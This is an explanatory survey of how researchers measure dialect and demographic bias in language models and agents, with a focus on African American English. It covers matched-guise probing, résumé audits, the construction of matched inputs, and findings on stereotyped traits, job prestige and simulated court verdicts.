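# Dialect and demographic bias in large language models and AI agents: how it is measured and whether it persists

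## What dialect and demographic bias mean in a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next, using patterns in a very large body of human writing. Dialect bias is a difference in a model's judgement, decision or service that comes from a text's dialect when the meaning is the same. Demographic bias is the wider category, which also includes differences that come from a name, a stated race or gender, or some other sign of group membership. Much of the research is American and compares African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools teach.

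A pair of tweets illustrates such a difference. The SAE version begins "He is upstairs right now and I'm down here getting ready" and ends "Night night". The AAE version begins "He up stairs right now and I'm down here getting ready" and ends "nite nite". In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) put both versions in one prompt and asked a model to score them from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The model gave the SAE tweet a 2 for both incoherence and unsophistication, and the AAE tweet a 5 for both. For articulation, the SAE tweet got a 4 and the AAE tweet a 2. The tweets scored the same on six traits, including intelligence and politeness, and the AAE tweet scored lower on aggression.

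This pair is a single example, printed as an illustration, and it is imperfect. "Nite" is a difference in spelling, not grammar, so the model may have marked that down. The prompt also asked about the "content" of each tweet, but the answer form listed the scores under "Person 1" and "Person 2", so it is a little unclear whether the model was describing the text or its writer. Still, the message itself had not become less coherent.

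### AAE has its own grammar

"He up stairs" follows a pattern in AAE, though a reader who knows only SAE may take it for a slip. AAE speakers often leave out "is" and "are" but almost always keep "I'm" and "it's", according to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS, an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages. In the tweet, "is" is missing after "he", but "I'm" and "its" are both there.

The best-known feature of AAE is habitual "be". "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, and it can be true when she is silent. An AAE speaker can say that baptismal pools "be behind the choir stands" as a generalisation about churches, but cannot say it of one particular pool, because a single pool doesn't move and so cannot be there habitually. Habitual "be" and the omission of the verb appear together in "She be telling people she eight", an example from APiCS's *Uses of the habitual marker*. The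 telling takes "be" because it happens repeatedly, while the girl's age takes no verb. A third marker is "BIN", pronounced with heavy stress. "Sue BIN singing" can mean that Sue started singing a long time ago and is still singing.

These rules matter when testing for bias. Changing "Sue be singing" to "Sue is singing" turns a statement about Sue's habits into one about the present moment. If a model responds differently to the two sentences, it may be responding to their different meanings rather than to the dialect.

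To linguists, a dialect is any variety of a language that a group of speakers shares, with regular patterns of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. By this definition, SAE is also a dialect. In December 1996, the school board of Oakland, California, decided to take AAE into account in teaching. The Linguistic Society of America responded with its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), which described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected labels such as "slang" and "broken English". The Society added that people distinguish languages from dialects mostly on social and political grounds. For example, Swedish and Norwegian are considered separate languages although their speakers generally understand each other, while speakers of different Chinese "dialects" often cannot.

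Many Black Americans speak AAE, but not all do, and some AAE speakers are not Black, as Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) point out in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*. They cite estimates that 80–90% of Black Americans speak it, whereas the APiCS chapter describes it as a working-class variety, so the count depends on how AAE is defined. A test that varies dialect therefore measures a response to dialect, and any conclusion about race requires a further inference.

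### Overt and covert bias

A language model shows overt bias when it treats people differently because of a group named in the prompt, for example by rating an applicant lower because the prompt says the applicant is Black. It shows covert bias when it responds to a cue, such as dialect, and the prompt doesn't name a group. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from social scientists who described a "new racism" in the United States after the civil rights movement, one that avoids racial terms but keeps the negative beliefs.

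A model can look fair on one test and unfair on the other. A developer who checks only what a model writes about "Black people" learns little about how it treats someone who writes in AAE and never mentions race. Rita Orji, who studies dialect bias in housing, told Smith (2026, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*) that people can lose a home or a job without learning that the way they speak was the reason.

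Researchers disagree about whether overt or covert bias is worse, partly because some name a race and others name a dialect. Hofmann and colleagues asked models about African Americans, and the overt answers were far more favorable than the covert ones. Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect instead, which often made the scores more unequal. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) also found that labelling people as dialect speakers increased bias more than the dialect text did. It seems quite possible that developers have trained models to be careful about race but much less careful about dialect, in which case these findings do not conflict.

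### Descriptions, decisions and service

Bias can do harm in at least three ways, and a model may show one without the others.

A *stereotyped description* assigns traits to a person based on the group they seem to belong to. The tweet scores are an example. Nobody directly loses anything when a model calls a text unsophisticated, but the description can influence later decisions.

An *unequal decision* gives different outcomes to people whose cases are the same. Hiring, renting and sentencing are the usual examples, and accent can matter as much as grammar. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on University of Washington research in which Google and OpenAI models scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who had read the same script. Smith's interview describes a similar pattern among landlords in telephone studies that began in the late 1990s. Callers who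 sounded Black got fewer viewings and less information about advertised flats, often before anyone had asked about their income.

*Worse service* means that the system helps some people less well, without judging them. They may have to repeat or rephrase everything, which takes time and patience. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six openly available models tended to continue AAE text in SAE, as if the writer had made mistakes. Researchers have documented worse service for longer in speech recognition. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 study of systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM that found error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

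These kinds of bias are sometimes hard to tell apart. When a model gives an AAE tweet 5 out of 5 for incoherence, it may be reproducing a stereotype about Black speech, or it may have failed to parse the sentence. The score is the same in both cases, but better comprehension of AAE would fix the second problem and might not fix the first.

### When a difference is unfair

A measured gap shows that a model's outputs differ between dialects or demographic groups. Calling that difference unfair also requires judging whether the task justifies it and how it harms the people it disadvantages.

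A chatbot that replies in AAE to people who write in AAE, and in SAE to everyone else, produces outputs that depend on dialect. Whether this is bad depends largely on what users want. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which they preferred in seven settings. Respondents tended to want SAE in formal settings, were more open to AAE in casual ones such as text messages, and often wanted an option to switch between the two. A chatbot that always replied in SAE would therefore pass a test for equal treatment but not give some respondents what they asked for.

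A rental application is an easier case. An applicant's grammar has no bearing on whether they will pay the rent, so it is hard to imagine a justification for scoring AAE lower. An exam in SAE writing falls somewhere between. The examiner may fairly mark down a missing "is" because the exam tests SAE conventions, but may not conclude from it that the candidate is lazy. Whether a feature of a text is relevant therefore depends on the question being asked, and no statistic can determine it.

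### Two experiments on people

The methods for finding these gaps are older than language models. Researchers first used them on human listeners and employers.

In 1958 and 1959, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues studied what people in Montreal thought of English and French speakers. They published the study in 1960, and Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* quotes their account of the design. They took a passage of French philosophical prose that lasted two and a half minutes when read aloud, and translated it into fluent English. Four bilingual men each recorded it in both languages, and two more men supplied filler voices. Listeners heard the ten recordings, believing that each was a different man, and rated the speakers' personalities. Because the same man made both recordings in each pair and the message did not change, the researchers could attribute any difference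 in ratings to the language. They called the two recordings "matched guises".

*Thirty Years After Bill 101* (Kircher, 2014) reports that the 130 listeners, whose average age was 18.5, favoured the English guises whether they spoke English or French. Kircher's explanation is that groups with lower standing often absorb the wider society's low opinion of them. The attitudes the technique measures can change. By 1984, after Quebec had made French its sole official language, another team found that young French speakers still gave English more status but now felt as warmly about French as about English.

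Soukup doubts that the disguise was ever necessary. In a trial run in Oman, a young man recognised his own aunt's voice and still rated her as much less educated when she spoke Baluchi, a minority language, than when she spoke Arabic. This is only an anecdote, but it is relevant to testing a model, which can receive two versions of a text in separate prompts or both at once, as with the tweets above. Soukup also reviews a second criticism, which is harder to answer, that matched guise studies tend to let one way of speaking stand for one group, although people change how they speak to suit the situation. Someone who texts friends in AAE may well write a cover letter in SAE, and a test built on cover letters in AAE would then describe a situation that seldom arises.

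The other experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), measured what employers did. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé an African-American-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. They picked the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Jerome, which is statistically distinctive but which many people did not recognise as distinctive.

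Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names. The researchers estimated that a White-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience would. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for applicants with African-American-sounding names.

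About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called nobody back. Of the rest, 111 favoured White-sounding names and 46 favoured African-American-sounding ones. The overall preference for White-sounding names therefore appears only across many employers, and one employer's choice proves very little.

A test that sends identical applications under different names and compares the decisions is a correspondence audit. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and they knew the purpose of the study. Written applications avoid both problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan note three limits of the method: callbacks do not show who would be hired, some employers may not have noticed the names, and names are an imperfect proxy for race because many Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black name. These limits also apply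 when a language model replaces the employer.

### From single answers to agents

Both designs compare one response with another. Companies now also use language models as agents, which take actions over several steps, such as calling software tools or changing records. An agent handling a refund request might read the customer's message, look up the order, check the policy, ask a question and then issue or refuse the refund. In a multi-agent system, several model instances pass text or decisions to one another to produce one result.

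Bias in single answers could grow or shrink over these longer processes, so we can't infer the final result from it. In a hypothetical example, if an agent misreads 2% of messages in SAE and 4% in AAE, independently each time, and never recovers, the chance of at least one misreading over ten messages is 18.3% for the SAE writer and 33.5% for the AAE writer. The gap grows from two percentage points to about fifteen. But agents can recover, for instance by asking what the customer meant. And if the policy grants a refund on any order less than thirty days old, the agent's impression of the customer may not affect the decision.

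Bias could persist in agents in several ways. An agent might serve some users worse, so that a customer who writes in AAE gets fewer problems solved or needs more turns to solve them. An agent's behavior might also depend on its own assigned identity. Developers often give a model a persona, such as a profession, race or gender, and an agent told that it is a Black woman might handle the same task for the same user differently from one told that it is a White man.

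Differences may grow or shrink as agents pass work along. An agent that writes its summary of a complaint in SAE may remove the dialect, and the bias with it, before the next agent sees it. Or it may write that the customer was "incoherent", and the next agent, which cannot see the original message, must rely on that description.

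## Choosing the group signal and building matched inputs

A tester first has to decide how to signal a person's group to the model. The tester can state the identity, use a name associated with the group, write the message in a dialect or, if the model accepts audio, play a voice recording. A model can appear to favour a group under one signal and disfavour it under another, although researchers often treat the signals as interchangeable.

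### What each signal brings with it

A stated identity is the cleanest signal. The tester can change "Black" to "White" and leave every other word alone, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from that word. But people rarely state their race when they ask a health question. A model may also treat the statement as a request to tailor the answer. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for the strong effects of stated identity in its tests.

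Names are more natural, since many applications already have the user's name. But a name can suggest social class, age and religion as well as race, and a rare name may be unfamiliar to the model. Some names are also ambiguous. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives the examples of Jean, a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and Sameer, which suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. Weeber and colleagues accepted a name for a group only if at least 90% of the people with that name in North Carolina's voter records belonged to it. This rule couldn't work for non-binary people, so the researchers used names that men and women share and relabelled the group "unisex".

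Using many names reduces the influence of any single unusual name. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) drew names from three sources with little overlap and found that all three sets changed the models' answers in almost the same way. But a longer list does not remove the effect of social class if most of its names suggest the same class.

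Dialect changes the message itself, so it shows how a model responds to grammar and vocabulary, but it also tends to carry associations with informality, region and class. AAE has no obvious White counterpart. Tonneau and colleagues compared it with plain SAE, which people of all races write, because a dialect spoken mainly by White people would have added its own associations with region and class.

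Speech includes pronunciation, which writing captures only partly. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that tests on speech could measure it more directly, although people on social media show much of it in their spelling. A recording also gives clues to the speaker's age and sex, and its quality depends on the microphone. Having one person record both versions, as Lambert did in Montreal, removes most of these differences. If a separate program transcribes the speech before the model receives it, the tester also has to work out whether an error came from the transcription or the model.

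### Where dialect text comes from

*Real posts with human rewrites* start from text that a person chose to write. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE versions. In one tweet, the writer is happy to wake from a bad dream "cus they be feelin too real", which the rewriter changed to "because they feel too real". This keeps the meaning, because "they feel" can also describe what usually happens. But the rewriter also corrected the spelling of "cus" and "feelin", an easy mistake to make, so the pair no longer isolates grammar.

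Hofmann and colleagues also tested unpaired tweets in the two dialects. Pairing removes differences in topic, but if AAE speakers tend to write about different things, it may also remove part of what triggers a model's prejudice against them. The two approaches gave broadly consistent results, so this is less of a concern for that study.

*Rule-based conversion* uses a program that applies known features of AAE to SAE text, such as dropping "is". It takes little work and is repeatable, and the tester knows exactly which features changed. However, it doesn't capture how people phrase things. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) found that even the heaviest rule-based conversion reduced models' accuracy less than rewrites by AAE speakers did. In one rewrite, a speaker changed "encode the answer" to "wrap it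 up", which no list of grammar rules would produce.

In *model-written conversion*, a language model translates the text. The result reads more fluently, but models represent AAE inaccurately. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared interviews with AAE speakers to interviews generated by three models. The human speakers used "ain't" in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences, compared with 254 for Gemma 2 and fewer than one for GPT-4o mini. All three models underused habitual "be", with 5 to 14 cases per 10,000 sentences against 30 for the human speakers. The generated interviews also dwelt on poverty, gangs and absent fathers. A model converting an existing message has less room to add such content, but its grammar may well be skewed in the same way.

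Conversion can also change too little. Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *That Ain't Right*, put trivia questions through an online AAE converter and had an AAE speaker review the output. One converted question reads "what else pushin' the Amazon rainforest toward a tipping point", which differs from casual English by a missing "is" and an apostrophe. They found no significant loss of accuracy on AAE questions. The models may have handled AAE well, or the questions may have contained too little of it to matter. The test also used only 100 questions, too few to detect a small loss.

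*Text from native speakers* is usually the best option when the tester can afford it. Lin and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems. Other AAE speakers edited the rewrites to sound natural, and non-speakers checked that the numbers and conditions were still there. GPT-4o then flagged possible errors for a person to review.

The typical fault in human rewrites is that they change the difficulty of the task. "Wrap it up" is natural but vaguer than "encode the answer". In another case, the AAE speaker's wording left it unclear whether a phrase was meant as the name for a piece of code, and GPT-4o missed the instruction. Some of the extra errors on human rewrites may therefore come from lost precision rather than dialect.

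### Building one matched set

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an internet provider's chatbot treats the same complaint differently in AAE and SAE. It helps to first list the facts that both versions must contain: the connection regularly fails at night, the customer has restarted the router, and nobody has returned the customer's call.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| SAE | My internet is usually down at night. I have already restarted the router, and nobody has called me back. |
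| AAE | My internet be down at night. I done already restarted the router, and ain't nobody called me back. |
| SAE with typos | My internet is usualy down at night. I have already restarted the ruoter, and nobody has caled me back. |

In the AAE version, "be" means "is usually", and "done" shows that the customer has finished restarting the router. "Ain't nobody" means that nobody has called, because in AAE a second negative reinforces the first. Everything else stays the same, including the spelling.

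An AAE speaker should read the AAE message without seeing the SAE one and say what has happened to the customer. If the reader thinks the internet is down right now, the pair has failed. The reader should also judge whether someone would plausibly send the message to a company. A likely objection is that it has three distinctive features in eighteen words. Habitual "be" is well known but infrequent (Dunlap and McCoy's figure is 30 in 10,000 sentences), so a test that uses it in every message exaggerates the dialect. The tester needs many sets of messages, with different features and complaints.

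It is better to have more than one reader check the matched inputs. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers reviewed 2,000 examples from a much larger collection of tweets that a model had translated into SAE and then back into AAE. In 91.3% of cases, all three agreed on whether the meaning had survived. They agreed less often, in 79.6% of cases, on whether the back-translated AAE sounded natural.

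The back-translation helps separate the effect of dialect from errors in translation. If a model labels the original tweet and the back-translated tweet "positive" but the SAE version "negative", dialect is a likely cause. If it labels the two AAE versions differently, the translation may have changed the meaning, and the researchers leave the example out. This check can still miss a translation error that the back-translation reverses. A translator might turn "my internet be down", which means it is usually down, into "my internet is down", and then turn "is" back into "be". The two AAE versions would match, but the SAE version would describe a different problem.

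Poorly matched pairs can create false evidence of dialect bias or hide real bias. Suppose a tester starts with "My internet is down tonight" and a program replaces "is" with "be". In AAE, this "be" marks something habitual, which conflicts with "tonight". A chatbot might reasonably book a technician for a recurring fault instead of checking for a local outage. The tester would record this as dialect bias, although the chatbot had responded to a different meaning. If the tester only changes the spelling of "tonight" to "tonite", the chatbot may answer both versions identically, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it handles AAE well.

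### How much spelling noise to add

A model might respond badly to any unusual text, and the version with typos tests for this. If the chatbot handles the typos well and the AAE badly, the problem is more specific to dialect. If it handles both badly, the unfamiliarity of the text is enough to explain the results. Customers who write in AAE still get worse help in that case, but the remedy may be different.

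The result depends on the number of typos. The example above has typos in three of its nineteen words. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, each word of the standard German text had a 50% chance of being altered. Half of the alterations changed a letter, and the other half added, removed or replaced a whole word. Models still showed more bias against dialect than against this noisy text on every trait except friendliness.

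That is a lot of noise compared with real text messages, in which roughly a quarter of words depart from standard spelling, according to research cited in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026). The heavy noise strengthens the German result, because the models showed less bias against even badly damaged text than against dialect. If they had shown more bias against the noisy text, the comparison would have been much harder to interpret, especially since the missing and replaced words could change the meaning.

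Matching the amount of noise to the size of the dialect change is usually better. Lin and colleagues did this with perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. For Llama 3.1 70B, average perplexity was 9.4 for the SAE problems and 17.5 for the AAE ones. They added errors to the SAE problems until they were as hard to predict as the AAE problems. Of the three models they tested, the two larger ones still did worse on the AAE problems.

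*Not Safe for All* (2026), which tests the safety filters of image generators, uses embedding similarity to match the amount of noise to the dialect change. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The method adds typos to the SAE prompt until its embedding is as far from the original's as the dialect version's is. It then averages the results over five random sets of typos, because a single typo in a word like "router" could change the answer.

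A similarity score cannot replace the native speaker. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found an average similarity of 0.92 between AAE tweets and their human rewrites, and more than 0.98 for rule-based pairs. SAE text with a few letters randomly swapped scored 0.956. A rule-based pair may score highly just because the program changed very little. For example, replacing "is" with "be" changes one short word, so the pair would probably score well even where the replacement changes the meaning.

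### Dialect compared with a stated profile

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) directly compared dialect with stated identity. They asked two openly available models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete each of 2,219 sentence openings in one sentence. The openings came from a dataset based on Wikipedia and covered gender, race, religion and politics. Three versions of the request included a profile of the user as a White, Black or Singaporean man. The other three had no profile and gave the instruction in SAE, AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The sentence openings were always in SAE.

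Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguists' descriptions. They chose not to use native speakers because free rewriting can change how difficult a request is. That concern is fair, but their choice left one artificial instruction to represent all AAE. As printed, that instruction also contains a respelling and a garbled phrase, and none of the six versions controlled for typos.

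Qwen completed every request. Gemma failed to complete 28.9% of them with the Black profile and 20.7% with the White profile. Without a profile, it failed on 5.4% in AAE, 4.5% in SAE and 0.8% in Singlish. For AAE, these figures don't really support Haq and Saldías's conclusion that dialect bypasses the model's safety filters, because Gemma failed slightly more often in AAE than in SAE. Most of the drop came from removing the profile, which also mentioned a job and asked for help, while the SAE instruction did neither.

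About 98% of these "refusals" were requests for clarification, such as asking for the rest of the sentence. Haq and Saldías count them because the user still doesn't get an answer. The resulting count is a reasonable measure of service but weak evidence about safety filters. The gap of eight percentage points between the Black and White profiles, which differed by one word, is more convincing.

The quality score was each answer's similarity to the original Wikipedia text, and typical scores were around 0.88. Answers for the Black profile scored about 0.008 lower than those for the White profile. Answers to the AAE instruction scored about 0.003 lower than those to the SAE one, and answers to the Singlish one scored about 0.007 higher. Answers to the AAE and Singlish instructions were also slightly more negative about their subjects than answers to the SAE one. These differences are statistically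 significant but tiny, and an answer can be useful without resembling the Wikipedia text.

Stating that the user was Black did more harm on Gemma than writing in AAE. Hofmann and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with models describing African Americans favorably and AAE speakers unfavorably. The two studies used very different tasks, since Hofmann and colleagues asked models to judge a person and Haq and Saldías asked them to help one.

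### Why signals for the same group disagree

The task cannot fully explain the disagreements, because Tonneau and colleagues found that signals produced different results even on the same task. They used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, salary and legal advice in cases where race and gender should make no difference. For each signal, they measured how much each answer differed from the answer to the same question without a signal. They also checked whether two signals for Black users shifted the same answers in the same direction.

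A correlation of 1 would mean that the signals had the same pattern of effects. The correlation between names and stated identities was about 0.84, but dialect's correlation with the other signals averaged only 0.49. The correlation between Black and White users under the same kind of signal was about 0.98. Adding a name to a prompt, for example, mattered much more than which race the name suggested.

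The direction of the bias also varied with the signal. In eight of the nine model-task combinations, at least one signal showed clearly higher outcomes for Black users and another showed clearly lower ones. A tester who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about a third of the time.

Weeber and colleagues tested six signals, none of them dialect, on seven models and also found that the differences between groups depended on the signal. A stated identity in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of 24 comparisons, real conversation histories in nine, and names in the developer's instructions in one. On two tasks, the pattern for Black and White users reversed between conversation histories and stated identities. Weeber and colleagues did report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between signals, but they correlated the answers themselves, which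 depend mostly on the question, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated only the changes.

One reason is that models often fail to infer race from some signals. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 9.7% of the time from AAE and between 8.6% and 35.6% from names, depending on the list. A model that shows no bias between two sets of names may not have connected the names with race, and it could still treat people unequally when it does.

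Another reason is that a signal can affect the answer without suggesting race. OLMo 2, the smallest of the three models, never guessed that an AAE writer was Black, yet it showed the largest differences between AAE and SAE. The AAE prompts had a lower reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, so the model may have been responding to simpler sentences. This would still affect AAE speakers more than others, though it is arguably not racial bias.

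Training probably matters too, since developers may have trained models to avoid bias about race more than bias about dialect, and naming a dialect increased bias in the German study.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several signals, checking what else each one changes, and reporting the results separately. Averaging the results could hide bias, because a model that recommended salaries 5% higher for one signal and 5% lower for another would appear to have none. The most useful signal is usually the one the system will receive in use, such as names for a résumé screener or customers' writing style for a support chatbot.

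## Testing what a model assumes about a speaker

The most direct use of matched texts is to test what a model assumes about the people who wrote them. Hofmann and colleagues adapted Lambert's Montreal experiment for this purpose and called their version matched guise probing. The tester gives the model a message in AAE or SAE and has it complete a sentence about the speaker. Each prompt contains only one version of the message and doesn't mention race.

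### How the score works

The tester puts the message inside an unfinished sentence, such as 'A person who says "I be so happy when I wake up" tends to be'. A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. The tester looks up the probabilities of a fixed list of words, such as "lazy" and "intelligent", whether or not the model would have chosen any of them. The tester then repeats this with the SAE version of the message.

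Each candidate word gets an association score, which is an average over all the pairs of texts:

q(word) = average of log [ P(word after the AAE text) / P(word after the SAE text) ]

A positive score means the word is more likely after AAE than after SAE, and a negative score means the reverse. The logarithm gives proportional increases and decreases equal weight, so a word that doubles in probability in one pair and halves in another has an average score of zero. The table shows invented probabilities for "lazy", with natural logarithms.

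| Pair | After AAE | After SAE | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

The average is 0.37, so "lazy" is typically about 1.44 times as likely after the AAE texts. If the same model gives "intelligent" probabilities of 0.006, 0.010 and 0.008 after the AAE texts, and 0.012, 0.010 and 0.010 after the SAE texts, the score for "intelligent" is −0.31.

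AAE moves this model towards "lazy" and away from "intelligent", but "intelligent" is still the more likely of the two words after all three AAE texts. The score measures how far the dialect shifts a word's probability, not which word the model would write.

The ratio also cancels out a word's general popularity, since a common word is common after both texts. The wording of the unfinished sentence could affect the scores, so Hofmann and colleagues used nine versions, including "The people say" and "What are one of her traits?". The adjective scores from different versions were closely correlated for the older models and somewhat less so for GPT-3.5.

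For tweets without a matching translation, the researchers averaged each word's probability over all the AAE tweets and over all the SAE tweets, then took the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages. GPT-3.5 was again less consistent than the other models. Its adjective scores from the paired and unpaired tweets correlated at only 0.19, mainly because it linked AAE with music and art in the paired tweets but not in the unpaired ones.

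The method needs access to a model's word probabilities, which companies often restrict. For GPT-4, OpenAI revealed only the five most likely next words. Hofmann and colleagues therefore restricted GPT-4's output to their list of adjectives and treated every adjective outside the top five as equally likely.

### The traits that models attached to AAE

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, although later researchers have built on the method.

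The candidate words came from studies of people's ethnic stereotypes. In 1933, the psychologists Katz and Braly gave college students a list of 84 adjectives and asked them to pick the five that best described each of several ethnic groups. For African Americans, the most common choices were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". Other researchers repeated the exercise in 1951, 1969 and 2012, and the answers became more favourable over time. Hofmann and colleagues kept the 37 adjectives that every model could produce as a single unit of text.

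For GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the five adjectives most associated with African American English (AAE) were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". T5 had the same five in a different order. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White", GPT-4's top five for Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

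The researchers also measured how highly each model ranked the adjectives that people chose in each decade. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and chance gives about 0.16. GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 answers and 0.23 against the 2012 answers. The other models they could test showed the same decline.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had ever recorded in people. This comparison is a little shaky because the students chose words that described a group, whereas the association score picks out words that are more likely for AAE than for SAE. If a model associated "religious" equally with both kinds of speaker, the word would score zero, however strong the association. The contrast between the covert and overt results is more convincing because both use the same score.

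The effects are also smaller than the lists of adjectives suggest. The researchers measured the strength of the stereotype by taking the average score of the adjectives that the 1933 students had linked to African Americans and subtracting the average score of the rest. The result was 0.19 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.09 for the smallest GPT-2. If these are natural logarithms, AAE made the stereotypical adjectives more likely relative to the others by about 21% in GPT-3.5 and about 9% in the smallest GPT-2. The models consistently favored the stereotypical adjectives for AAE, but this doesn't mean that they described most AAE speakers as lazy.

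### Whether AAE itself causes the shift

The tweet pairs are not perfectly matched. In one printed example, "I'm finna go to sleep", which means "I'm about to go to sleep", became "I am finally going to sleep". Another AAE tweet uses the n-word casually where the SAE version has "a guy". A model might well describe the AAE writer as rude because of that one word, regardless of how it responds to AAE grammar.

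Hofmann and colleagues avoided these problems in a second experiment by testing eight features of AAE separately, using very short pairs such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". All eight moved the models towards the 1933 stereotypes. Habitual "be" had the largest effect, with a strength of 0.11. Leaving the "s" off a verb, as in "she sing", had the smallest, at 0.01. Sentences with at least three AAE features also produced stronger stereotypes than sentences with one.

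On average, the models stereotyped AAE more strongly than the other nonstandard English tested, which suggests that they were not reacting only to departures from SAE. Randomly damaged SAE produced about half as strong a stereotype as AAE, even though it was much harder for the models to predict. An invented error, "he am going", produced none. Appalachian English, which shares features such as "ain't" with AAE, also had about half the effect of AAE, and Indian English had no significant effect on average. But results varied by model, and for RoBERTa, Indian English scored 0.046 and AAE 0.053, so it is hard to say that this model's prejudice was specific to AAE.

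The researchers ran the tests of single features, damaged text and other dialects only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so the evidence that AAE itself was responsible is weakest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models most like later chatbots. Failure to understand the dialect is probably not the main cause. Yang found that models recognise matched SAE and dialect texts as having the same meaning, and Hofmann and colleagues found more prejudice in models that predicted AAE better.

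### Hypothetical jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. On average, the models were slightly less likely to name one of these jobs after an AAE text. The jobs they linked least with AAE included psychologist, professor and economist, which usually require a degree. Those they linked most with it included cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian.

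Among occupations with a prestige rating, those the models linked more strongly with African American English (AAE) tended to have lower prestige. With the models combined, the strength of this link accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5 alone, the figure was 2% and the relationship was not statistically significant, partly because that model linked AAE so strongly with music and entertainment. The researchers could not run this analysis on GPT-4 because access to its probabilities was restricted.

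In the court experiments, the prompt presented a tweet unrelated to any crime as the defendant's statement and gave no other evidence. The models had to choose between "acquitted" and "convicted" for an unspecified crime, and between "life" and "death" for first-degree murder.

| | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions, all models tested | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Convictions, GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% |
| Death sentences, all models tested | 27.7% | 22.8% |
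| Death sentences, GPT-4 | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The method records a "conviction" when a statement makes "convicted" more likely relative to "acquitted". A model may give one word a higher probability before it reads any statement, so the researchers divided each word's probability after a statement by its probability without one. Suppose a model gives "acquitted" 60% and "convicted" 40% with no statement, and 55% and 45% after an AAE tweet. The method records a conviction because the tweet made "convicted" more likely, even though "acquitted" is still more likely overall.

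This adjustment is reasonable for detecting an effect of dialect from the gap between AAE and SAE, but the rates themselves don't predict how often a model would convict anyone. The smaller version of RoBERTa and the second-smallest T5 showed the opposite gap, choosing death more often for SAE.

### Larger models and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE text better and showed less overt prejudice, but tended to show more covert prejudice. In T5, the strength of the covert stereotype rose from almost zero in the smallest version to 0.11 in the largest. In RoBERTa, it rose from 0.12 to 0.17. GPT-2 doesn't fit the trend well, since its smallest and largest versions both scored about 0.09.

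The researchers also examined human-feedback training, in which developers train a model to produce more of the answers that people prefer. They compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the top overt adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05, as "brilliant", "imaginative" and "artistic" replaced "aggressive", "loud" and "lazy". The favourability of the top covert adjectives did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03).

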